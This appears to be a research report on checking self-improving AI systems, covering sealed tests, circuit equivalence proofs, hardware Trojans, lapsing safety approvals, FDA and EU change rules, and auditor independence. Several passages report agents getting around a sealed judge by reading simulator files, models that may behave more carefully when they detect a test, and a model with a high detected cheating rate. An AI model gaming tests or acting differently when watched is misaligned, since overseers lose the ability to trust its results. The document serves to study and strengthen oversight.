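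A robot controller's confidence in its own actions cannot replace an outside check. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behavior, points out that confidence scores measure whether an action looks familiar or reliable to the controller, not whether the task succeeded.

### Where sealed tests fall short

A test may be less secure than its designers believe. Wang and colleagues ran their official judge separately from the agents and hid the starting positions it used, but agents still found ways around these protections, such as reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

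A test that stays sealed can still mislead if its coverage is narrow. In one of Guo and colleagues' Breakout runs, a candidate passed the sealed test by raising the score from 12.7 to 14.2, but its performance in the separate evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. Luo and colleagues describe a robotics benchmark where coding agents lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when the evaluators introduced disturbances the agents had not been able to practice on.

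Tests of individual parts can also miss failures of the whole system. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) follows a simulated robot through 123 rounds of learning new skills. The system accepted 57 changes to its skill library, and each had passed every test. Yet the robot failed all 486 attempts at its refrigerator task and all 256 attempts at its cabinet task.

A fixed test also becomes less informative as the system improves, because eventually every candidate does well on it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues address this in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which replaces its AI evaluators during a run, but only at set checkpoints. A new evaluator must do better than the old one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system then discards the old evaluator's scores. The fixed examples keep the standard from drifting, but they also limit it to what they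 can measure.

Repeated use weakens a sealed test even if the agent never sees a score. Suppose a harmful change has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the agent proposes 20 such changes and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%. Each "accept" or "reject" also gives the agent a little information about the hidden cases. Wang and colleagues therefore use one set of cases for feedback during development and a separate set for a single grading at the end.

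The allowance for bad luck can also add up. With the 10% allowance in the earlier example, the program's score could fall from 20 to 18, then to 16.2, and to about 11.8 after five replacements. Comparing each candidate with the best earlier version, as well as with the incumbent, would prevent this decline.

A very strict test can also block improvements. Luo and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment in which a cautious acceptance rule admitted no updates. In separate runs, a system that adopted every update learned better than systems with acceptance rules. When a change could do serious harm, though, losing some improvements is usually better than accepting a harmful change.

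A sealed test also relies on the system behaving the same way during the test as it does in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. A language model could do something similar without special code. It might notice invented company names or unusually tidy files, infer that it is being tested, and act more carefully than it otherwise would. Keeping the cases secret beforehand doesn't prevent this, because the model has to read each case to attempt it.

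Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real work. To test an agent that deletes files, for example, they could replay past sessions on copies of the files. They can also run the same cases with and without obvious signs of a test. If the agent checks permissions more often when the signs are present, its test results overstate its caution. If it behaves the same way both times, it may have recognized both versions as tests.

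## How can a chip designed by a machine be checked?

When a machine redesigns an arithmetic circuit, engineers can often prove that the new version gives the same outputs as the old one for every allowed input. Such a circuit is simple enough for this kind of proof, unlike a language model, which may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The proof covers only the circuit's logic, so engineers also have to check that the chip runs fast enough, stays cool enough and matches the design they approved.

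### From code to silicon

An engineer or an AI system first describes the chip's circuit as text in a language such as Verilog, usually at the register-transfer level (RTL). RTL code specifies which values the chip stores at each tick of its clock and how it computes the next ones. A synthesis tool translates the code into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and their connections. Another program places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a set of geometric shapes for each layer of the chip. The factory then prints those shapes onto silicon.

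| Stage | Main checks | A fault they can find |
|---|---|---|
| RTL code | Automatic checks for suspicious code, simulation, proof | An adder that gives a wrong sum |
| Netlist | Equivalence with the RTL code, estimated timing | A gate that synthesis wrongly removed |
| Layout | Manufacturing rules, comparison with the netlist, timing with the actual wires | Two wires that touch by mistake |
| Finished chip | Electrical tests, imaging of sample chips | A broken wire or an altered circuit |

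*From GDSII to Wafer* (2026) describes the layout checks for superconducting quantum chips, and ordinary chips go through similar ones. A design-rule check compares the widths and gaps of the shapes in the layout with the factory's limits. A layout-versus-schematic check works out the connections from the shapes and compares them with the intended circuit. An electrical-rule check looks for problems such as short circuits and unconnected parts. Engineers can also calculate the wires' resistance and capacitance from the layout and simulate the circuit again with these values, as *Design of an Analog Memory Cell in 0.25 micron CMOS process* (2024) explains.

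### Proving that two circuits agree

Suppose a chip has an adder that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns a 10-bit sum. An AI system proposes a smaller version that leaves out the logic for the tenth bit and always outputs 0 there. Each input is at most 255, so the sum is at most 510, which fits in nine bits. The change should therefore be harmless.

To prove this, a verification tool joins the two versions into one larger circuit, called a miter:

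1. Send the same $a$ and $b$ to both versions.
2. Compare each old output bit with the matching new one using an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ.
3. Combine the results with an OR gate, which outputs 1 if any of its inputs is 1.

If $s_i$ is an output bit of the old version and $s'_i$ is the matching bit of the new one, the miter computes

$$d(a,b) = (s_0 \oplus s'_0) \lor (s_1 \oplus s'_1) \lor \dots \lor (s_9 \oplus s'_9)$$

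The output $d$ is 1 exactly when the two versions disagree. The tool runs a SAT solver, a program that looks for inputs that make a logical formula true, to search for values of $a$ and $b$ that give $d = 1$. If the solver proves that there are none, the two versions are equivalent. Otherwise it returns an example of inputs on which they disagree, which an engineer can check by hand.

A computer could check this adder by trying every input, since two 8-bit numbers have $2^{16}$, or 65,536, combinations. But two 64-bit numbers have $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about $10^{19}$ years. Random testing is no substitute, because if a 64-bit adder gave a wrong answer for just one secret pair of inputs, a trillion random tests would have about a 3 in $10^{27}$ chance of finding it.

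A proof can cover all these cases at once by using the structure of the circuit. Suppose the AI system also removes the logic for the ninth bit, because the rest of the chip never sends the adder a number above 127. The top bit of each 8-bit input is then always 0. The ninth bit of the sum is the carry out of the top column, which is 1 only if at least two of three bits are 1: the top bit of $a$, the top bit of $b$ and the carry from the column below. The first two are 0, so the ninth bit must be 0. This argument covers all 16,384 allowed pairs, and it would be just as short for a 64-bit adder.

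The engineer has the solver assume that no input exceeds 127, and the solver finds no difference between the circuits. But if the assumption is wrong, the chip can still fail. With $a = 200$ and $b = 100$, the old adder returns 300, or 0100101100 in binary, while the new one returns 0000101100, which is 44. The proof is still correct, because it covers only inputs up to 127. Somebody must separately prove that the circuits feeding the adder cannot send it a larger number.

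Google has published an optimization of TPU software that relies on a similar assumption. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up programs that compute on encrypted data. AlphaEvolve removed a conversion step from one program, which cut its running time from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds. The researchers justify the removal on the grounds that the inputs are always between 0 and 255, which the existing number format, bf16, can represent exactly. But bf16 would round 257 to 256, so engineers would need to recheck the optimization if a later version of the program produced larger values.

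Gorantala and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's programs on random and hidden inputs, and a person reviewed the best one before merging it. They call automatically checking that two versions of this kind of software are equivalent "currently an unsolved research problem". Circuits are easier to check because they have a fixed number of bits and no open-ended loops. If a circuit stores values between clock ticks, the checking tool must also show that the two versions agree at every tick after a reset.

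Proofs can be slow even for circuits. Multipliers, for example, are much harder for SAT solvers than adders. *CircuitsDNA* (2026) describes a program that evolves multipliers, some of them deliberately approximate, and checks that their errors stay within set limits. With a time limit of half a second, a solver alone passed no 16-bit candidates. Adding processors that tried every input allowed the search to progress, but this advantage disappeared once the solver had enough time. Trying every input is still useful for small circuits.

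Algebraic methods can handle arithmetic circuits that are difficult for ordinary solvers. In *Avoiding Big Integers* (2026), the proofs for one group of circuits took between 5 and 85 seconds each. Two multipliers at opposite ends of this range differed only in the type of adder used in the last step. A machine that searches only for small, fast circuits may therefore produce a design that is needlessly hard to verify.

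### What Google has published about AlphaEvolve's circuit

AlphaEvolve's 2025 change to a TPU circuit was similar to the adder example because it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. In a white paper, Google DeepMind calls the result "functionally equivalent" and reports that TPU designers validated its correctness. The goal was to reduce area and power while preserving the circuit's "core functionality", and the proposal had to pass "robust verification methods".

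These descriptions suggest equivalence checking, but Google has not said whether it used a solver, simulation or both, or published the circuit's bit widths or any assumptions about its inputs. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bits were unnecessary for every possible input, like the adder's tenth bit, or only for the inputs the rest of the chip was expected to send, like the ninth. They also can't repeat the check without both versions of the Verilog code.

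The white paper's one piece of independent evidence is that Google's synthesis tools, which process the code later in the design flow, found the same saving. Such tools normally remove logic only when they can establish from the code that the circuit doesn't need it, so the change was probably correct. It also probably made little difference to the finished chip, since the tools would have removed the bits anyway.

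Google DeepMind did not say how anyone verified the "counterintuitive" circuit that Jeff Dean described in 2026, so there is less public evidence about it. In principle, equivalence checking works even on a circuit that engineers find hard to read, because the proof doesn't depend on a person finding the design intuitive.

### What equivalence checking leaves out

Equivalence checking needs an old version for comparison. If an AI system designs a circuit with a new function, engineers have to write a specification, which may omit something important, as in the earlier file-deletion example. They often write a simple, slow program as a reference model and compare the circuit with it. The reference model also needs review, especially if the same AI system wrote it.

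Two circuits can also be logically identical but run at different speeds. On a chip whose clock ticks a billion times a second, each result must arrive within one nanosecond. Suppose an AI system replaces a fast 64-bit adder with a smaller one that passes the carry from column to column, and each column takes 20 picoseconds. In the worst case, the sum takes 1.28 nanoseconds, and the chip stores a wrong value even though the logic is correct. Engineers look for these faults with timing analysis, which adds up the delays along the paths through the circuit.

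Heat can cause the same kind of failure. A circuit whose gates switch more often uses more power, which heats the chip and may slow its signals. Two equivalent circuits can also differ in what they reveal to an attacker. If an encryption circuit's power consumption depends on its secret key, an attacker who measures the power may be able to recover the key.

### Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit

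A machine can also use physical effects that do not appear in the circuit diagram. The best-known example is in Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and connections software can change.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using up to 100 cells, with no clock or outside components. A signal passed through each cell in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones' cycles. Thompson's program began with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then produced more offspring from the better configurations, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the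 best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that led to the output, and about half of the cells and wires were not on any of them. In a separate test, he held as many cells constant as he could without changing the circuit's behavior, which left 32 that it needed. Some of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit, even though its own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

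If a tool deleted the logic in those cells as redundant, an equivalence checker would find no logical difference, but the real circuit would stop working properly. The circuit worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

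This result does not mean AlphaEvolve's circuits are likely to contain similar effects. Thompson deliberately removed the restrictions that engineers use to keep a circuit's behavior understandable, such as a common clock, and scored each design by its behavior on one physical chip. AlphaEvolve instead edited ordinary Verilog code, and its proposal had to preserve the circuit's function. The risk would increase if designers gave an AI system more freedom over the layout and rewarded it based on measurements from real hardware. Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that a design could not succeed by relying on the quirks of one chip, but he was not certain this would work.

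### How often is AI-written hardware code correct?

Success rates for AI-written hardware code range from nearly perfect on short exercises to very low on parts of real chips. *EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) got the high scores by letting a model revise its code repeatedly after running tests. *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (2026) used modules from an encryption core, a memory card controller and a processor, and *ChipBench* (2026) included parts of processors. *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had eight models reconstruct, complete and repair existing designs, and checked the results by formal equivalence.

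| Source | Task | Functionally correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hsin and colleagues | Short exercises from the VerilogEval v2 benchmark | 98.1% |
| *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* | 60 modules from real designs | 45.0% |
| *ChipBench* | Parts of processors | At most 22.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Fill in a missing part of a design | 28.2% for the best model |
| Wang and colleagues | Describe a design in English, then rebuild it from the description | 23.1% for the best model |
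| Wang and colleagues | Repair a reported bug | 12.0% for the best model |

These figures probably understate what the best current models can do. Wang and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the 45.0% result came from a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks also differ in difficulty. In the rebuilding task, a model fails if its description leaves out one necessary detail. GPT-4o's description of an error-detecting circuit, for example, referred to updating "certain bits" without identifying them. When the models could describe the designs in Python instead of English, the best success rate rose to 52.1%.

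The high scores have weaknesses too. Hsin and colleagues found inconsistencies in VerilogEval's reference designs and problem descriptions, so a correct answer could be marked wrong or a wrong one marked correct. They also judged designs by tests, whereas Wang and colleagues required proof that a design matched the original.

One failure shows why this matters. Wang and colleagues asked models to fill in the part of an 8-bit circuit that signals overflow, meaning that a result is too large or too small to fit. The circuit could both add and subtract. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the standard textbook formula for addition:

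$$(a_7 \land b_7 \land \lnot s_7) \lor (\lnot a_7 \land \lnot b_7 \land s_7)$$

Here $a_7$, $b_7$ and $s_7$ are the top bits of the inputs and the result, which are 1 for negative numbers. The formula reports an overflow if two numbers with the same sign produce a result with the opposite sign. This is correct for addition but not for subtraction. For example, 100 − (−100) is 200, which is more than the circuit's maximum of 127, so the circuit should report an overflow. But $a_7$ is 0 and $b_7$ is 1, so both halves of the formula are 0 and it reports none. The circuit would pass a test suite that tried only additions, but equivalence checking rejected it.

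Code for a chip can compile but not work, or work but still make a poor circuit. On the real modules in *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL*, 75.0% of the code had valid syntax, but only 45.0% worked. *GRADE-RTL* (2026) tested nine models on ten designs and found that functional correctness did not guarantee a good hardware implementation.

A high error rate is tolerable when an AI system rewrites an existing circuit, because equivalence checking can reject every faulty draft. It is more serious when the circuit has a new function. *ChipBench* also tested AI systems on writing reference models in Python, programs that engineers could use to check a new circuit. Fewer than half were correct, so a team that let an AI system write both the circuit and its reference model would have little reason to trust a comparison between the two.

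### Does the finished chip match the approved design?

The proofs so far cover only files. A factory could still make a chip that differs from the approved layout, either by mistake or because somebody inserted a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change. Electrical tests catch many manufacturing defects, but they can miss a Trojan that stays inactive until it receives a rare input. Many chips also test themselves by running a fixed set of inputs and compressing the outputs into a short signature. An attacker who knows this procedure may be able to design a Trojan that leaves the signature unchanged. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) addresses this threat.

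The most direct check is to take a chip apart. Technicians polish or etch away one layer at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software can then compare the images with the layout file. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on reverse engineering chips, cites several such methods, including SEM2GDS, which uses deep learning to look for malicious modifications.

Some layers are much harder to inspect than others. The 2015 paper reports that high-quality imaging of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring, costs 16 times as much as imaging a metal layer. An attacker can also alter the dopants, small amounts of added elements that determine how a transistor behaves, without changing any wires. Imaging can reveal this in theory, but the paper describes it as extremely difficult in practice for large modern chips.

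Because imaging destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. If a share $f$ of the chips contains a Trojan and the inspectors examine $n$ chips chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes an altered one is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If somebody changed the pattern used to print every chip, inspectors need only one chip to have an example of the change. If only 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of ten has less than a 10% chance of including one. Inspectors who have an altered chip must still notice the change. To measure how often they would, someone can secretly add changes to copies of the layout file and have the inspectors compare those copies with images of an ordinary chip. This test requires no extra manufacturing and shows how many harmless differences the software wrongly flags.

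Inspectors can check a chip without destroying it by measuring its power consumption or other physical signals. According to the 2015 paper, these measurements typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 the size of the original design. On a chip with 10 billion transistors, a Trojan of nearly a million transistors could go unnoticed. Designers can add circuits that detect tampering, but an attacker at the factory could alter those circuits as well.

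## Does a safety approval survive later changes?

A safety approval is valid only while the conditions the reviewers relied on remain true. A chip that exactly matches its approved layout, or a program identical to the one that passed every test, can still become unsafe when something outside it changes. Later changes to the system also weaken an approval, because each carries a small risk of its own.

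### A saved permission becomes unsafe

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the rules change after approval. (They are not the group behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.) They asked language models to revise small programs that take protected actions for a user, such as writing to a file, so that the programs would cost less to run. The models stayed the same across generations of programs.

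The original programs checked the user's permission before every action. In one set of experiments, a full check cost 12 units, and looking up the version number of the user's access token cost 1. A program could save money by storing the result of a full check and running the check again only when the version number changed. This was safe under the original rules, and programs that did it passed every test.

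After four generations, the researchers introduced new rules, one of which let a user's permission depend on somebody else's. For example, if a manager gives an assistant access to some files and then loses that access, the assistant loses it too. But the version number of the assistant's token doesn't change, so a program that relies on the stored result keeps using the files.

Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had revised, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail at permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. All 72 copies of the original programs also remained correct, because they still made the full check.

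A reviewer could have recorded that the approval assumed permission changes only when the token changes, even though nobody could have tested for a rule that did not exist yet. Whoever introduced the new rule would then have known which approvals to reopen.

### Which program runs?

The unsafe program sometimes stayed in service after the fault was discovered. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used OpenEvolve, an open-source tool for evolving code, and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both keep an archive of programs with their test scores. The researchers ran 48 histories, introduced a new rule after the eighth revision, and continued to the hundredth.

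Choosing the program to run by its recorded score left 22 histories with the same unsafe program to the end, although each of those archives contained a correct one. Retesting the archived programs and choosing among those that passed led to 48 choices, all correct on the main tests.

In one history, an unsafe program from the third revision had scored 0.108 under the old rules and would have scored zero under the new ones. Correct programs appeared at the ninth and thirteenth revisions, but the unsafe program still ranked first because it kept its old score. Once the researchers updated the scores, the system switched to the program from the thirteenth revision without writing any new code.

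All 22 unsafe programs came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the problem is not limited to that model. In a test with Casbin, a real tool for enforcing access rules, unsafe programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed in place because of old scores.

Retesting can only find faults that the tests cover. On separately written sequences of events, 6 of the 48 retested choices were unsafe, compared with 24 of those that relied on old scores. One program stored a decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated the number, which made an outdated decision about request B look current.

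The experiment with 72 histories shows where retesting matters most. In each generation, the system chooses which program to run and which program the model should revise next. The researchers varied the evidence behind each choice separately.

| Evidence for choosing what to revise | Evidence for choosing what to run | Unsafe at the end, main tests | Unsafe at the end, separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
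| Old results | Old results | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| New tests | Old results | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Old results | New tests | 0 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| New tests | New tests | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Retesting only the program that would be revised left every unsafe program in service. Retesting the program that would be run took about 23% more testing, and the resulting programs still cost 36% less to run than the originals.

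### Which program should the model revise?

Which version of a program a model revises affects how quickly it produces a repair. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had failed and gave the models the same information about the failures in both conditions. In one condition, the models revised the failed program. In the other, they revised the original without putting it into service.

After six rounds, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder left 14 programs unsafe when they revised the failed version, but 1 when they started from the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one. Restarting from the original is therefore good advice for weak models but makes little difference for strong ones.

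### What happens when every candidate fails?

Many systems keep the current program whenever they reject a proposed replacement, as Guo and colleagues' sealed test does. This is sensible if the current program is still safe. But if new tests show that it is unsafe, and the model's two proposed replacements also fail, the system will keep running a program that has failed its tests.

In one set of runs, Zhang and colleagues counted 346 generations in which an unsafe program stayed in use after full testing had begun. Each time, the current program and both proposed replacements had failed, and the system kept the current program. Qwen3 Coder accounted for 345 of these generations. The 346 generations came from only nine starting programs, so they are repeated examples of one mechanism and don't measure how common it is.

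| Rule when nothing passes | What runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | The program that has just failed | 14 of 42 failed programs still unsafe after six rounds |
| Fall back to the original | The first program, if it is still correct | Correct in all 252 rounds (42 programs, six rounds each) |
| Roll back after retesting | An earlier program that passes the current tests | Correct in all 252 rounds |
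| Pause | Nothing | No unauthorized actions, but no work either |

An operator who rolls back to the last approved version has to retest it, because it may also be faulty. From each of 72 histories, the researchers took the latest program that had passed the complete old test suite. Of these programs, 20 were unsafe under the new rules and another 15 made other errors.

Pausing is for cases where no earlier version is safe. In 24 histories, the researchers introduced a requirement that every existing program failed, including the original. The model produced a working repair in the first round in 23 histories and in the second round in the other. The pausing rule therefore interrupted service for one round, during which the rule of keeping the incumbent ran an unsafe program. A pause would be more harmful in a hospital or a power station, where stopping can itself be dangerous, so the operator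 needs to have a safe way to stop in place before making the first change.

Programs could still improve under these protections. In the main study of 288 runs, rollback with retesting produced a correct final program every time and cut running costs by an average of 43.5%. When models optimized freely and tests became thorough only at the fourth generation, savings averaged 60.9%, but only 193 of the final programs were correct. These savings exclude the cost of testing, which outweighs them if each program handles only one batch of work before the next revision. At 100 batches, rollback cost about 35% less than the original, including testing.

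The tasks were small and artificial, and each began with a correct program and reliable tests. In more realistic airline and retail conversations, Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that repeated revision made unauthorized actions more common. The experiments are better evidence of how a failure can persist than of how often one will occur.

### How small risks add up

Changes that each look safe can interfere with older behavior or with one another. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents could write new rules for themselves after a failure. A separate program replayed the failed session and up to two sessions that contained successful behavior, then decided whether to keep the rule.

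The system rejected 383 rules on this evidence. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had fixed the original failure but damaged something that previously worked, though some of the apparent damage may be random variation between runs. The system also retests all the accepted rules together, since two rules can each pass alone and conflict when combined.

Even a very good reviewer will eventually accept a bad change, just as an agent that tries often enough can get a harmful change past a sealed test. If each change has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe and getting through, and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in $N$ changes is $1-0.999^N$. That is about 10% after 100 changes, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. The software company in He and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it would reach 1,000 in less than a week. If unsafe changes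 tend to arrive in clusters, the chance of at least one getting through is lower, but each failure is more likely to be accompanied by others.

An overseer can limit the total by demanding stronger evidence for each successive change. However the risks depend on each other, the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use this to bound the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives an explicit schedule for the error allowed in round $k$:

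$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\,\log^2(k+1)}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the total allowance, and $Z$ scales the shares so they add up to it. If the total is 5%, the first round gets about 3% and the thousandth gets about 1 in 3 million. Both methods limit the risk of adopting a change that fails to improve a measured score, not the risk of adopting an unsafe one. Wu and colleagues also say that their short demonstration does not establish how accurate the error limits are over a long series.

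### Scrivens's limit on classifiers

Ever stricter standards may also block nearly every useful change. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, claims to prove this for gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe from measured features. The claim rests on this preprint and a companion preprint of experiments, both by Scrivens alone.

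Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts change $n$ if it is unsafe, and $t_n$ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens wants a gate that meets two conditions:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}t_n = \infty$$

The first keeps total risk bounded, and the second lets the system go on accepting useful changes forever. If safe and unsafe changes can produce the same evidence, then

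$$t_n \leq C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. As the gate accepts fewer unsafe changes, it must also accept fewer safe ones. Suppose $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/n^p$ with $p$ greater than 1. Then $t_n$ can shrink no more slowly than $1/n^{p\beta}$. Under Scrivens's assumptions, $\beta$ can be close enough to 1 that $p\beta$ is also greater than 1, so the sum of the $t_n$ is finite. The system eventually stops improving.

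The effect is large even over a finite series. Suppose the gate relies on one score per change, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. A gate that accepts only 0.1% of unsafe changes will then accept only 1.8% of safe ones. If the $\delta_n$ must sum to at most 1 over a million changes, the gate can accept at most about 87 safe ones.

The mathematics of each step is standard, as Scrivens acknowledges, so the result depends mainly on its assumptions:

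- Safe and unsafe changes overlap in the evidence they produce. If designers restrict the system to changes that they can tell apart perfectly, the limit disappears.
- The changes are continuous adjustments to weights. The theorem does not directly cover edits to code or circuits, which are discrete.
- The allowed error falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$. Scrivens concedes that the conclusion can fail for slower schedules such as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$. The schedule in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* has this form, although the limit for a finite series still applies.
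- The evidence about each change does not improve over time.

The last assumption is the easiest to question, because overseers could test more as their standards rise. With 100 independent measurements of each change, a difference of one standard deviation becomes a difference of ten, and the gate can reject 99.9% of unsafe changes while accepting almost all the safe ones. But repeating the tests adds no evidence about a fault that appears only on inputs outside them.

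### Verification as a way out

A gate that accepts only changes it has proved safe makes no errors to accumulate, provided the proof and its assumptions are correct. Scrivens proposes a simple gate of this kind for neural networks. Take a robot controller whose path stays at least a distance $m$ from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. Suppose that altering the weights by one unit can shift the path by at most $L$. Any version whose weights are within

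$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

of the tested version must then also avoid the obstacles. In one experiment, $m$ was 0.326 and $L$ was 44.57, so $r$ was about 0.007. The gate measures the distance from the version that passed the full check, so a series of small steps cannot carry the system outside the safe region. When it reaches the edge, the overseer repeats the full check and starts a new region from there.

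Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, reports that 18 classifiers failed the two conditions, while this gate accepted 500 out of 500 changes without error. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the classifiers had to judge much larger changes, of which the gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million. The classifiers' thresholds also did not become steadily stricter, so their errors were bound to add up without limit.

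The guarantee depends on $L$. Scrivens calculated a provable value for networks of up to 17,408 weights, but had to estimate it for larger models and some other experiments. In one of five runs with a simulated robot arm and obstacles, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. Like any proof, this one covers only the specified property. For a language model with 7.6 billion weights, that property was passing a check with ten adversarial prompts. The model passed every time, but with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 full checks failed, and so did the final model.

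### Approval in advance

Regulators face this problem in practice with medical software that its makers keep retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original device. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each significant change (McDermott Will & Emery, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*).

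Vecchione summarizes the plan's three parts in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The right-hand column gives a hypothetical plan for software that looks for tumors in scans.

| Part | What it must set out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes that the manufacturer plans | Retrain the software on images from two new scanner models |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, validate and install them | Test on unseen scans, and install only if the software finds at least as many tumors as before |
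| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | Accuracy may fall on older scanners, so test those too |

A significant change still needs a new submission if the plan does not describe it or if it departs from the protocol, for example by using an easier test. Using the tumor software to diagnose a different disease would also generally fall outside the plan, because that changes the purpose for which the FDA authorized it.

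The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification (European Commission, *Article 43*). Such a modification can also shift legal responsibility to another company. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

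The European Commission's *Recital 128* helps to interpret the exception. It describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and requires the first assessment to cover the resulting changes. However, it gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment.

### Can anyone foresee a change that the system invents?

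Neither approach excludes a change just because software makes it. The FDA's 2023 draft already covered modifications that software implements automatically, according to McDermott Will & Emery. But a device that retrains itself by an approved method follows someone else's plan, while an agent that invents a new way to store permissions chooses the kind of change as well as making it.

Whether a provider can foresee such a change depends on how precisely it must describe the change. A provider cannot foresee an invention if it has to describe the exact edit. If it can define a range of permitted changes, the system is free to find unexpected ones within that range. Scrivens's safe region is such a range for weights, since it covers every version within a fixed distance, including versions nobody has thought of.

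A provider might go further and ask for advance approval of any change that passes a certain test. This fits the wording of Article 43(4) poorly, because the provider must determine the changes and the system's performance in advance, not only how to judge them. Approving changes this way would also be unwise, because a system searching for changes that pass the test would tend to find its gaps.

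Even a precise description of a planned change may not be enough. A provider could have foreseen that an agent would store permission decisions to save money, and a regulator could reasonably have approved this under the original rules. But the provider would not have foreseen the later change to the permission system. An advance approval should therefore list the outside conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes.

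For the agent that deletes files, the approval might cover changes to caching but not to the permission check, and require each new version to pass the current tests. The approval might expire after 50 changes, or as soon as an administrator alters the permission system. The agent would then return to an earlier version that passes the updated tests, or stop deleting files until a reviewer approves a new version.

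## Who counts as an independent reviewer, and what must they see?

An independent reviewer judges a change without having drafted it or standing to gain from its approval. Such reviewers are hard to find for changes inside an AI company, because outsiders see very little without the company's permission, which usually comes with conditions. In June 2026, METR (2026) published what it called an independent evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. The post still reported that the model had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness.

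A reviewer can therefore be independent in one respect and dependent in another, and it is better to check each respect separately.

### Five tests of independence

The most familiar test of independence is who pays the reviewer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits for the companies that build the most capable models. They say that payment should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring more work. In other industries, auditors' independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An AI auditor could easily exceed that because there are so few frontier developers. METR avoids the problem by taking no payment from the companies for assessing them. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of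 about $71 million in six months.

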